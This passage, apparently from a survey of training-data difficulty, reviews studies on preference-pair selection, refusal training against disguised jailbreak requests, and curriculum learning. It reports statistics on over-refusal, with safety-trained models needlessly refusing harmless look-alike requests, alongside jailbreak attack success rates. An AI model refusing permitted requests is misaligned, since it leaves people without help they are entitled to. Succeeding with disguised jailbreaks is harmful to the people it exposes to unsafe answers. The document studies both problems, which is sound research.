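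Weaker models do not always learn more from easier data. In another experiment, Yadav and colleagues trained models on either GSM8K or a harder set of competition problems, then tested them on numerical competition problems. The easier GSM8K data was better for the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models but worse for the 0.5-billion-parameter one, which scored 16.3% after training on GSM8K and 22.1% after training on the three lowest levels of the competition set. The weakest model apparently benefited more from practice on the kind of problem in the test than from easier problems.

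Difficulty also matters much less when the model gets more detailed feedback than a pass or a fail. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, a teacher model gave feedback on every token of the student's own answers. Training on problems the teacher always solved led to nearly the same final accuracy as training on problems it never solved. Removing problems the student already solved every time helped by only about half a point. A middling pass rate therefore seems to matter because of the pass-or-fail reward, not because of a general law of learning.

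For refusal, a pass-or-fail reward would make hard prompts more important as a model becomes safer. Suppose a model already handles a harmful request safely 99% of the time. In about 92% of groups of eight, every answer would be safe and get the same reward, so those groups would provide no training signal. For about half of the disguised requests that Gupta and colleagues tested, Llama 3 8B gave no harmful answer in 64 attempts, so most reinforcement learning on that half would be wasted. SFT and DPO don't have this problem, because their training signal doesn't require the model to produce both safe and harmful answers.

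## Helpfulness and the difficulty of preference pairs

An open-ended request, such as one for travel advice, has no answer key. Experiments on helpfulness therefore usually train a model on preference pairs and use another language model to judge its answers. In AlpacaEval 2, the most common test, the judge compares the model's answers to 805 requests with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Judges tend to rate longer answers higher, so researchers also report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder requests.

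### Leaving out the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues tested whether hard pairs are worth training on. They used four SFT models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs, and a cleaner set from the company Argilla, with about 7,000. They ranked the pairs by validation loss, which is the DPO loss on a pair from a model that did not train on it. For all four models, training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, or on the easiest 60% of the Argilla pairs, gave a higher win rate than training on the full dataset.

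They turned the finding into a method, Selective DPO. It scores every pair with copies of the model trained on random halves of the dataset and discards the pairs with the highest average loss. It then trains a fresh copy of the original model on the rest with ordinary DPO, from easiest to hardest.

The table shows how win rates changed, in per cent, when Selective DPO on the easiest half of UltraFeedback replaced ordinary DPO on the whole dataset. The last two rows come from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reran the comparison with a newer judge, GPT-4.1.

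| Experiment | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Mistral 7B | 12.5 → 28.9 | 15.1 → 27.1 | 10.4 → 17.0 |
| Original, Llama 3 8B | 15.5 → 25.3 | 18.2 → 24.9 | 15.9 → 24.1 |
| Rerun, Mistral 7B | 4.7 → 5.5 | 5.1 → 3.9 | 10.0 → 10.2 |
| Rerun, Llama 3 8B | 16.8 → 30.4 | 9.4 → 8.9 | 20.4 → 20.5 |

Gao and colleagues report that the plain win rate rose by 9 to 16 percentage points. With length controlled, the gain is about 7 points for Llama and 12 for Mistral. In the rerun, both models did slightly worse with length controlled, even though Llama's plain win rate nearly doubled. Much of Llama's gain probably came from writing longer answers, a tendency that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

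In the rerun, Selective DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 3.3% on a third model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, against 19.5% for ordinary DPO, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair result. The original figures are probably a little too high, because Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut after seeing how models did on the same 805 requests, though with a different judge. Arena-Hard is the fairer test because it played no part in that choice. The original gains there were 7 to 8 points, and the rerun found almost none.

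Selective DPO compares a small easy set with a larger mixed one, but the case for easy pairs has other support. Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on three sets of 5,000 pairs, one for each level of difficulty. They measured difficulty by the gap between UltraFeedback's ratings of the two responses, counting larger gaps as easier. The model did best when trained on the easiest pairs and worst when trained on the hardest. *Less is More* (2025) likewise recommends pairs with large gaps for DPO.

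Wibisono and colleagues isolated difficulty more cleanly. They assumed access to an oracle, an ideal reward model whose scores count as the truth, and counted a pair as easier when the gap between its two responses' scores was larger. Since the oracle defines which response is better, wrong labels can't explain the result. Easier pairs still worked better, both for DPO and for training reward models, and the advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the whole dataset, with a fifth of the training compute.

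Easier data also gave better results when Wibisono and colleagues used GRPO, whereas Pikus and colleagues got their best GRPO results on the hardest mathematics problems. But the two studies involve different kinds of difficulty. A right answer to a mathematics problem earns the full reward and a wrong one earns nothing, however hard the problem is. In a hard preference pair, the two responses are almost equally good, so the comparison contains less information.

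### Why hard pairs do harm

Gao and colleagues checked three possible explanations, using Mistral 7B and the Argilla pairs. The first was wrong labels, but swapping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. Swapping only the UltraFeedback labels that a reward model disagreed with is a more informative test, and it raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to just 15.4%, and Llama's from 18.2% to 19.1%.

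The second explanation was that hard pairs come from a different distribution, so a model moving on to them forgets what it learned from the easy ones. To test this, Gao and colleagues mixed some randomly chosen pairs into every batch, so the model kept seeing both kinds. Performance still fell when the hard pairs arrived. The third explanation was a badly chosen learning rate, but raising or lowering it neither prevented nor delayed the drop.

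The printed examples suggest that some pairs may also be hard because they contradict the preferences in most of the dataset. In each of the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is in a babyish voice, full of giggling and bouncing, and the preferred one is plain. In one of the three hardest, the preferred response begins "Oh my gosh!" and rambles about football tickets, while the rejected one is a plain "Yes." A model that has learned from most of the dataset to avoid such a voice would have a high loss on this pair, however simple the question. Three examples can't show how common such pairs are.

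Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view with a different method in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*. A model wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became the preference pair. The researchers measured a prompt's difficulty by the average score of ten answers, with lower averages meaning harder prompts. To test whether hard prompts were less useful only because the best of five poor answers is still poor, they tried choosing the preferred response from 20 answers, or taking it from a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither change improved on the original data.

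Pang and colleagues blame the DPO loss instead. When two responses share most of their wording, lowering the probability of the rejected one can easily lower the probability of the preferred one too. SFT avoids this because it trains only on the preferred response. They therefore used DPO on most of UltraFeedback, then SFT on the 7,387 pairs with the smallest rating gaps. Llama's length-controlled win rate rose to 14.4%, from 9.4% with DPO alone, and they report that discarding those pairs worked less well.

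That suggests hard pairs can contain useful answers even when comparing those answers is unhelpful. But the result is fragile. When Pang and colleagues moved about 18,700 pairs to SFT instead, the length-controlled win rate was only 6.5%, worse than with DPO alone. The successful version also scored lower than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, by 16.6% to 20.4%.

### Whether stronger models can use harder pairs

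If hard pairs exceed a model's capacity, a larger model should be able to use more of them. Gao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. They trained each model on the Argilla pairs from easiest to hardest and measured its win rate along the way, with ten runs for each size. They then fitted a parabola to the measurements and took its peak as the best share of the data to train on. The peak came at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

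The experiment does not separate difficulty from the amount of training. By the 81% mark, a model has trained on harder pairs than at 64%, but also on about 1,200 more pairs. Larger models may keep improving for longer, however hard the extra pairs are. Training models of each size on the pairs in random order would help distinguish these explanations.

The fitted curve adds more uncertainty because a parabola falls as steeply as it rises. If the true win rate climbs, levels off and then drops suddenly, the fitted peak could be some way from the real one. All three models also came from one family, and a single reward model judged them.

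Even if the shift is real, it doesn't show that stronger models benefit from pairs that are harder for them. The percentages are positions in a ranking, not levels of loss. The largest model probably has a lower loss than the smallest one at the same position, so the pairs at the two peaks could be about equally hard for their respective models.

Taken at face value, the curves show a limited crossover, since adding the pairs between roughly the 64% and 81% marks helped the largest model and harmed the smallest. But adding the hardest fifth of the pairs harmed even the largest model, and the experiment did not compare equal numbers of easy and hard pairs.

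Xiao and colleagues compared training each model on the hardest quarter of the UltraFeedback prompts with training it on the same number drawn at random from the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the last column averaged over three random draws.

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
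| Tülu 3 8B (after SFT) | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The last two models have the same number of parameters and come from the same pretrained model, so they allow a rare comparison of strength without a difference in size. Easier prompts beat harder ones by 5.3 points for the weaker model and by only half a point for the stronger. Mistral fits this pattern less well, since it started about level with Tülu but lost only half as much from hard prompts.

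Length also affects this comparison. Tülu's answers were about 40% longer after training on easier prompts than after training on hard ones. Without length control, its win rates were 32.1% after training on easier prompts and 18.8% after training on hard ones, a gap more than twice as large as the length-controlled one.

The hardest quarter of prompts also differs from model to model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct may do reasonably well even on its hardest quarter, in which case the gap is small because it had few really hard prompts to learn from. However, the hardest quarters overlap a good deal. For two of the models, the difficulty rankings had a correlation of 0.68, and the hardest quarters, of roughly 15,000 prompts each, shared more than 9,000 prompts.

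Hard pairs therefore seem to harm stronger models less, and Wibisono and colleagues also found that the advantage of easy pairs was greatest for smaller models. But neither experiment showed hard pairs to be better than easy ones for strong models. On this evidence, a developer could use easy pairs throughout. Hard pairs might still be better for much stronger models, since the largest model that Gao and colleagues or Xiao and colleagues trained had only 14 billion parameters.

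### The case for hard pairs

Qi and colleagues give the opposite advice. They measured each pair's implicit reward gap with a preference-trained Llama 3 model, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and trained Tülu 3 8B on them with DPO. They compared this method with five alternatives, including a version of Selective DPO that also kept 10%. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for their method and three of the alternatives, on each of their four datasets.

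| Dataset | All pairs | Random tenth | Selective DPO, a tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 19.9% |

The hardest tenth beat a random tenth on every dataset, but only by about one point. With 805 requests, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so no single dataset's result is convincing, though the consistency across datasets is some evidence of an effect. A random tenth also did nearly as well as the full dataset, and better on Skywork, so any selection method had little room to improve the results.

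The comparison with Selective DPO is not fair. Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback and warn that keeping too few of the easiest pairs also lowers performance. A tenth is probably too few. Qi and colleagues also say the method chooses pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues choose them by validation loss, so it is unclear whether the two groups ran the same method.

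Some of the disagreement comes from the word "gap". An explicit gap is the difference between the scores that an outside reward model gives the two responses. An implicit gap measures how strongly the language model itself favours one of them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that earlier work found benefits from large explicit gaps and from small implicit ones. Both can be right, because the most useful pair would have a clear difference that the model has not yet learned to recognise. They score each pair by

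$$M = |\text{explicit gap}| - |\text{implicit gap}|$$

The absolute values protect against wrong labels. In one pair, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model correctly favoured the other response by 5.5. The pair's score is $6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7$, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. Without the absolute values, it would be $6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7$, and the mislabelled pair would look like an excellent training example.

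Huang and colleagues trained two models on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores. Their length-controlled win rates were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than with a random 40%. Selecting by this score also worked better than selecting by either gap alone.

This can reconcile Qi and colleagues with Wibisono and colleagues. When one response is clearly better, a pair is easy by the explicit gap, but it can still be hard by the implicit gap if the model doesn't yet distinguish the two responses. Gao and colleagues found that the two measures are largely separate. Explicit gaps, whether from a reward model or from GPT-4, overlapped heavily between pairs with low, medium and high validation loss.

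The findings of Qi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues still conflict, even though both use implicit gaps. The timing of the measurement may matter. Huang and colleagues measure the implicit gap before preference training, when a small gap means the model has not learned the distinction yet. Gao and colleagues measure it after a copy of the model has trained on half of the dataset, so a pair that is still hard is one the copy did not learn from that training. Qi and colleagues use a different model that has already had preference training, and the pairs with small gaps may include both kinds.

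How much hard pairs help depends on the test as well. Qi and colleagues also trained reward models and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. On difficult chat comparisons, training on the hardest tenth of the Skywork pairs gave 77.9% accuracy, against 68.9% for all pairs and 64.3% for a random tenth. Hard pairs may well help a reward model make fine distinctions. On reasoning, however, accuracy was 61.4% for the hardest tenth and 83.5% for all pairs. A random tenth did almost as badly, at 63.4%, so most of that loss came from having less data.

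### How far these tests are from the training data

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are weak out-of-distribution tests. Their prompts are new to the model, but they are general requests much like those in UltraFeedback. Language models also judge the responses in both the tests and UltraFeedback, so a model can raise its win rate by learning to produce what such judges rate highly, including longer answers, without becoming more helpful to people.

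Gao and colleagues also ran tests further from the training data, where the results were less favourable to easy pairs. On the GSM8K word problems, all four models did worse after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. Gemma's accuracy fell by less than a point, Qwen's by 2 points, Llama's by 6 and Mistral's by 16, from 30.4% to 14.5%. Gao and colleagues explain Mistral's result by noting that mathematics was common among the discarded pairs, and that the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style instead of the format that the test requires. When they kept the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50%, Mistral's accuracy recovered to 28.6%.

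Ignoring a required format is a failure of helpfulness that AlpacaEval 2 did not detect. The share of easy pairs that works best for one test can evidently be too small for another. A developer who chose the share by win rate alone might discard examples that matter for less conversational tasks.

These results may not apply to complex instructions, which are a more demanding test of helpfulness. Xiao and colleagues count a prompt as hard when the model's answers to it get low scores. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in open preference datasets, both preferred and rejected responses tended to score higher on requests rated as more difficult. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's ratings of difficulty agreed with their measure more than 85% of the time. The results may conflict because Xiao and colleagues scored the model's own answers rather than those already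 in a dataset. Either way, a low score does not reliably identify a complex request.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a set of 58 new constraints on a model's output that a program can check. Most models did much better on the 25 familiar constraints in an older benchmark, IFEval, which suggests that they had overfitted to that small set. IFBench is a better out-of-distribution test than AlpacaEval 2 because the model has to follow kinds of instruction that it has not practised.

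Training can improve performance on such instructions. *VerIF* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on five types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. The model improved on most types of constraint in IFEval, including some it had not trained on, though it improved more on those it had. The researchers expect a richer mixture of constraints to help further. That benefit would come from variety, as in the beanbag experiment, and could occur even if the added constraints were no harder than the original ones.

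## Refusal training on the requests a model most often gets wrong

Before 2024, publicly available safety datasets contained few well-disguised harmful requests, and models trained only on undisguised ones were still easy to fool. *WildTeaming at Scale* addressed this with WildJailbreak, a dataset whose disguises draw on about 5,700 groups of tactics. But a model that has already learned to refuse handles many disguised requests easily. Gupta and colleagues therefore selected training requests by how often the model answered them harmfully, and compared them with a random selection.

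### Selecting the hardest requests

The experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, two Meta models that had already had safety training. For each model, Gupta and colleagues measured the harmful rate on the same 5,000 WildJailbreak requests, using 64 answers to each, and kept only the requests that got both harmful and safe answers. The training needed a failure to correct and a safe answer of the model's own to copy. This left 2,388 eligible requests for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller one.

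They then used SFT to train each model on five different sets:

- the hardest half of the pool
- a random half of the pool
- the same number of ordinary harmless requests, as a control for the effects of fine-tuning itself
- the hardest half, alternating with an equal number of harmless look-alikes written in the style of a jailbreak
- the random half, alternating with the same look-alikes

The model itself wrote all the training responses, and each request had the same response in every set. So better-written refusals can't explain a difference between hard and random selection.

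The random half contains about half of the hardest requests, so this compares hard requests with a mixture of hard and easier ones. Estimating roughly from the published distribution, the models had answered harmfully about 40% of the time on requests in the hardest half and a little over 20% of the time on those in the random half.

The table gives attack success rates on new disguised requests from WildJailbreak and the share of new harmless look-alikes that each model refused.

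| Training set | 8B: attack success | 8B: look-alikes refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
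| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Without look-alikes in training, the models gave very few harmful answers, mainly because they refused almost everything that resembled a jailbreak. They also refused between 32% and 55% of plain harmless requests, up from about 5%. Selecting the hardest half made little difference here because attack success was already close to zero.

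Selection mattered more once the harmless look-alikes were included. Training on the hardest half instead of a random half lowered attack success by 2.8 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.4 points for the 3B model. It also raised the refusal rate on the look-alikes by 19 and 14 points, respectively.

### Whether the exchange is worthwhile

Suppose the 8B model receives 1,000 disguised harmful requests and 1,000 harmless look-alikes. Training on the hardest half then prevents 28 harmful answers and causes 190 needless refusals. This trade is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least seven times as bad as a needless refusal. For the 3B model, the figure is about four. The most dangerous answers are easily that much worse, but mild ones may not be. If look-alikes are more common than real attacks, harmful answers must be even worse to justify the refusals.

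If the two kinds of error count equally, neither mixed set improved on the original models. The 8B model's two error rates added up to 34% before training, 38% after training on the random half with look-alikes, and 54% after training on the hardest half with look-alikes.

Part of the safety gain from hard selection may be extra caution, which a developer could get more easily by using fewer look-alikes. A straight line between the two results for the random half gives a rough estimate of how much. On that line, a model that refuses 49.0% of look-alikes would have an attack success rate of about 6.0%. The 8B model trained on the hardest half reached 5.1% at that refusal rate. By this estimate, extra caution would explain about two thirds of the 2.8-point gain, and better selection would explain the rest. The proportions are similar for the 3B model. The true curve may not be straight, so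 settling this would require an experiment that varies the share of look-alikes.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half led to fewer needless refusals because it included easier harmful requests, which taught the models to make finer distinctions. Another possible explanation is that the harmful requests a model most often gets wrong look the most innocent, so a model trained to refuse them could easily start refusing requests that really are innocent.

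The choice of look-alikes may have made this worse. Gupta and colleagues selected the harmful requests for difficulty but not the harmless ones. They also dropped any look-alike that the model refused in all four sampled answers, which removed the hardest harmless examples. They did not test selecting both kinds of request for difficulty.

### What the two models show about strength

Hard selection helped both model sizes by a similar amount. Compared with random selection with look-alikes, it reduced attack success by 35% for the 8B model and by 50% for the 3B model.

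Before training, the 3B model refused fewer harmless look-alikes than the 8B model, but it refused more after every kind of training on disguised harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that telling harmful requests from look-alikes depends partly on a model's capacity. It does not mean that hard examples are worse for weak models, because the model more affected by hard selection varied with the test set. Training on the hardest half of the examples instead of a random half added more refusals for the 8B model on the WildJailbreak look-alikes (19 points against 14), but more for the 3B model on similar prompts from WildGuardMix (18 points against 11). Hard selection also made both models safer and more prone to refuse.

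The hardest halves had similar average rates of harmful responses, so the two models trained on requests they failed about equally often. The results therefore can't show whether a stronger model would benefit from training on requests it fails more often.

Other evidence suggests that size alone does not explain the smaller model's needless refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on all four kinds of WildJailbreak data. The smaller model refused 1.6% of harmless requests that look harmful and the larger one refused 2.4%, while attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate on both. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 existing models on about 1,100 requests of this kind and found no consistent link between size and over-refusal. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 78% of the requests, and a 405-billion-parameter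 one complied with 56%. However, these models had different safety training, which could easily hide an effect of size.

### How far the result carries

Gupta and colleagues trained only Llama models that could already refuse, and ran each experiment with one random seed. The WildJailbreak test has about 2,000 disguised harmful requests, so the 2.8-point difference between the two 8B models has a standard error of about 0.8. The choice of test requests probably doesn't explain the difference, but another training run might have produced a larger or smaller one.

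The comparison also mixes the effect of which requests were selected with the effect of their order. The models saw the hardest half from hardest to easiest, and the random half in random order. Gupta and colleagues decided to report results at the halfway point of the pool after looking at the distribution of difficulty. They chose that point because the 8B model had answered most of the remaining requests harmfully no more than three times in 64. That is a sensible reason, but choosing the point in advance would have been more convincing.

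The main test is also fairly close to the training data, because its requests are new but come from the same source. WildGuardMix is a slightly better test of generalization, though many of the same researchers built it. When the training data included look-alikes, training on the hardest half lowered the 8B model's attack success rate on WildGuardMix only from 3.2% to 2.9%, and training on the random half raised it to 4.4%. The 3B model improved more clearly, from 6.5% to 1.8% with the hardest half and to 3.8% with the random half. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, both of these training sets brought attack success below 2%, so selecting harder examples could make little difference.

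Dropping the requests that a model always answered harmfully had little effect here, since there were fewer than ten for each model. It could matter more for a model with weaker safety training. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 harmful political requests to generate training data. After one attempt, 19.9% of the requests still had no acceptable refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%. The researchers do not claim that adding the requests recovered this way improved the trained model, so it is still unclear how much the hardest cases contribute.

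### Harmless requests near the boundary

Harmless requests that the model tends to refuse are also hard examples. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that over-refusal is most likely for harmless requests that lie close to harmful ones in the model's internal representations. A random sample would miss many of these, so several research groups have written them deliberately.

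Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, made 248 harmless requests by removing only the harmful part from harmful training requests. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They attribute over-refusal to innocent phrases in harmful requests, such as "Can you help me", which a model learns to associate with refusing. They compared the 248 requests with about 22,000 general instructions, using each set as the harmless part of the training data. An "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which had little tendency to refuse beforehand, refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems after training with the general instructions and 1% after training with the 248 harmless requests.

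Dropping one detail from each look-alike, which made it less similar to the harmful original, raised the refusal rate on ordinary requests from 21% to 55% and lowered attack success from 8.0% to 3.5%. Earlier tests had shown that models refuse the closest look-alikes most often, so the hardest examples were also the ones that did the most to limit over-refusal.

López-Ávila and colleagues had another reason to write such examples. They wanted a model to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same subjects. Training only on refusals made Qwen3-8B much safer in general, but raised its refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest from 2% to 74%. They then rewrote each harmful request as a pair of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, and added about 5,000 of the harmless ones to the training data.

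Zhang and colleagues added only harmless requests that look harmful. They trained base models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 of these requests. The response to each one explains which reading of the request is safe, answers it in that sense and warns about the unsafe reading.

The table shows how adding look-alikes, or using them in place of general instructions, changed the two kinds of error. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully or did not refuse.

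| Comparison | Needless refusals | Failures on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues: look-alikes added to the hardest half (8B) | 83.8% → 49.0% | 2.1% → 5.1% |
| Xue and colleagues: look-alikes instead of general instructions (Llama 3) | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| López-Ávila and colleagues: harmless versions of harmful requests added | 32.9% → 4.2% | 8.1% → 12.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues: look-alikes with explanatory answers added (Llama 3 8B) | 42.6% → 1.2% | 5.3% → 4.4% |

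In the first three rows, over-refusal fell by 6 to 12 points for every one-point rise in failures on harmful requests. That is a good trade-off unless a harmful answer is much worse than a needless refusal. Preference training had a similar result. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) used DPO on harmless requests with alarming wording, such as "How can I bomb the test at school", and reports 46% fewer needless refusals with a 4.8% loss of safety.

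Only Zhang and colleagues reduced both errors. Their scoring may have helped, because it counts a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless requests, and their training responses teach that kind of answer. The improvement was also smaller on a test from another source. The share of harmless requests that the 8B model handled acceptably rose from 45% to 65% on the hard part of OR-Bench, and from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test. Still, all five base models improved greatly on FalseReject's test, and the smallest reached 96%, so a small model can learn to answer such requests.

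Hard look-alikes can also make a small dataset more effective. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, combined 1,200 harmful requests with 1,200 harmless ones. They rewrote each harmless request until a safety classifier flagged it but a stronger model still judged it harmless. They selected the harmful requests to cover many kinds of risk, not for difficulty. On a combined measure of safety and helpfulness, a Llama model trained on these 2,400 examples scored 82.3, compared with 79.4 when trained on all 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak. A Qwen model scored 87.1 with the smaller dataset and 79.7 with WildJailbreak.

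The result depends heavily on the test. The Llama model refused 11% of FalseReject's harmless requests after training on the small set and 49% after training on WildJailbreak. But Li and colleagues based their rewriting method on the one used for FalseReject, so this test favours their data. On XSTest's hand-written prompts, the model refused 35% of the harmless ones after training on the small set and 6% after training on WildJailbreak. A model that learns to answer one kind of harmless look-alike may still refuse another.

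*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a different method to select 700 of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples, and training on those 700 gave about the same safety as training on all 40,000. When an automatic judge picked out unsafe cases instead, it took 5,616 examples to get a similar result. Choosing informative examples can evidently greatly reduce the training needed, whether or not it improves the balance between safety and over-refusal.

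### The wording of the refusal

Over-refusal also depends on the wording of the training responses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the wording of the responses to the harmful requests. The original responses opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gave a reason. After training on these, Llama 3.1 8B did not fully answer 61% of XSTest's safe prompts. When Kim and Kim removed the stock phrase and kept the reason, the figure fell to 29%. It fell further, to 20%, when the reason also named the specific harmful action.

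Removing the phrase had little effect on safety. Harmful answers stayed at 2% on one set of blunt requests and rose from 2% to 6% on another, and the model resisted disguised requests about as well as before. Kim and Kim argue that the stock phrase encourages a model to react to alarming words, whereas an explanation makes it focus on what the user wants. A comparison of easy and hard requests could therefore be misleading if the hard ones also came with more specific explanations.

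The source of the training responses also matters. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers to harmless requests with verified answers from the model being trained. Needless refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while harmful answers rose modestly.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) also used the model's own answers, but didn't rank requests by difficulty. They recorded how a model answered a blunt request, then trained it to give the same answer when the request was disguised. This worked better against jailbreaks than training the model's internal activations to match across the two versions. The method suits models that already refuse the blunt request, because it extends that refusal to disguised versions, but it can't correct a model that answers the blunt request harmfully too.

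### Dual-use requests

Neither a refusal nor a full answer is right for some dual-use requests, such as detailed questions about a virus, because the information has both legitimate and dangerous uses. If a model is trained either to refuse or to comply, its answer depends on a guess about the user's intent. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for setting off pyrotechnics when a request was worded one way, but refused when the same request was worded differently.

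OpenAI changed the reward to avoid this, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. Its reward is the product of the two, 0.18. A bare refusal might score 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2, while a general overview that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training then favours the overview over both the refusal and the detailed answer.

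Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training by giving two otherwise matched models the same amount of safety training, one with each method. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In automatic grading, the new model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. On questions related to biological weapons, the two models were equally safe, but the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

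The improvement came from a different reward, not from harder requests, so it is not evidence that difficulty helps. But it suggests that some of the conflict between safety and helpfulness comes from allowing the model only two responses. The explanatory answers in FalseReject avoid that restriction and also reduced both errors.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method suits stronger models especially well. GPT-5, which was trained with it, was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use requests and also more helpful. Writing a useful answer without the dangerous details is probably harder than refusing, so a stronger model may gain more from the method. But GPT-5 and o3 also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, and the matched comparison tested models at only one level of strength.

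## Presenting examples in order from easy to hard

Most of the experiments on helpfulness and refusal changed which examples a model saw. The order of the examples could also matter, since a model might learn more from a hard example if it has already mastered easier ones.

Curriculum learning is training that starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that early experiments in the 1990s, which withheld some examples at first, had conflicting results. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues formalised and named the idea in 2009.

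A common method starts with a small pool of easy examples and adds harder ones until the pool includes the whole dataset. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained over 25,000 image classifiers to test this method. As a control, they also grew the pool in random order. With ordinary training, the random-order pool did as well as the easy-to-hard one, and neither clearly beat simple shuffling.

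Easy-to-hard order did help the classifiers when some labels were wrong or when training lasted about one or five passes through the data instead of 100. Fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes, and preference data often contains wrong labels, so a curriculum might be more useful there. But the classifiers learned from scratch, whereas a language model knows a great deal before fine-tuning starts.

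### Staged-Competence step by step

Curri-DPO applies curriculum learning to preference pairs. It trains with DPO in three stages, first on the easy pairs from all prompts, then on the medium pairs, and finally on the hard pairs. The model trained in each stage becomes the reference model for the next. Within a stage, the pairs come in random order.

Kumar and colleagues extended the easy-to-hard order into the stages themselves. Their method, Staged-Competence, has four steps:

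1. Score each pair by its embedding margin, which is high when the base model's own answer is closer to the safe response than to the unsafe one. Sort the pairs from easiest to hardest.
2. Split the sorted list into three equal buckets.
3. Train on the easiest bucket with DPO, drawing each batch from a pool that starts with the easiest 1% of the bucket and gradually grows to include all of it.
4. Make the trained model the new reference model, then repeat step 3 with the next bucket, and so on.

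At step $t$ of a stage with $T$ steps, the pool contains the easiest fraction $c(t)$ of the bucket:

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}, \qquad c_0 = 0.01$$

A quarter of the way through a stage, this is $\sqrt{0.9999 \times 0.25 + 0.0001}$, or about 0.50, so the pool already includes the easier half of the bucket. The harder half is added more slowly, over the remaining three quarters.

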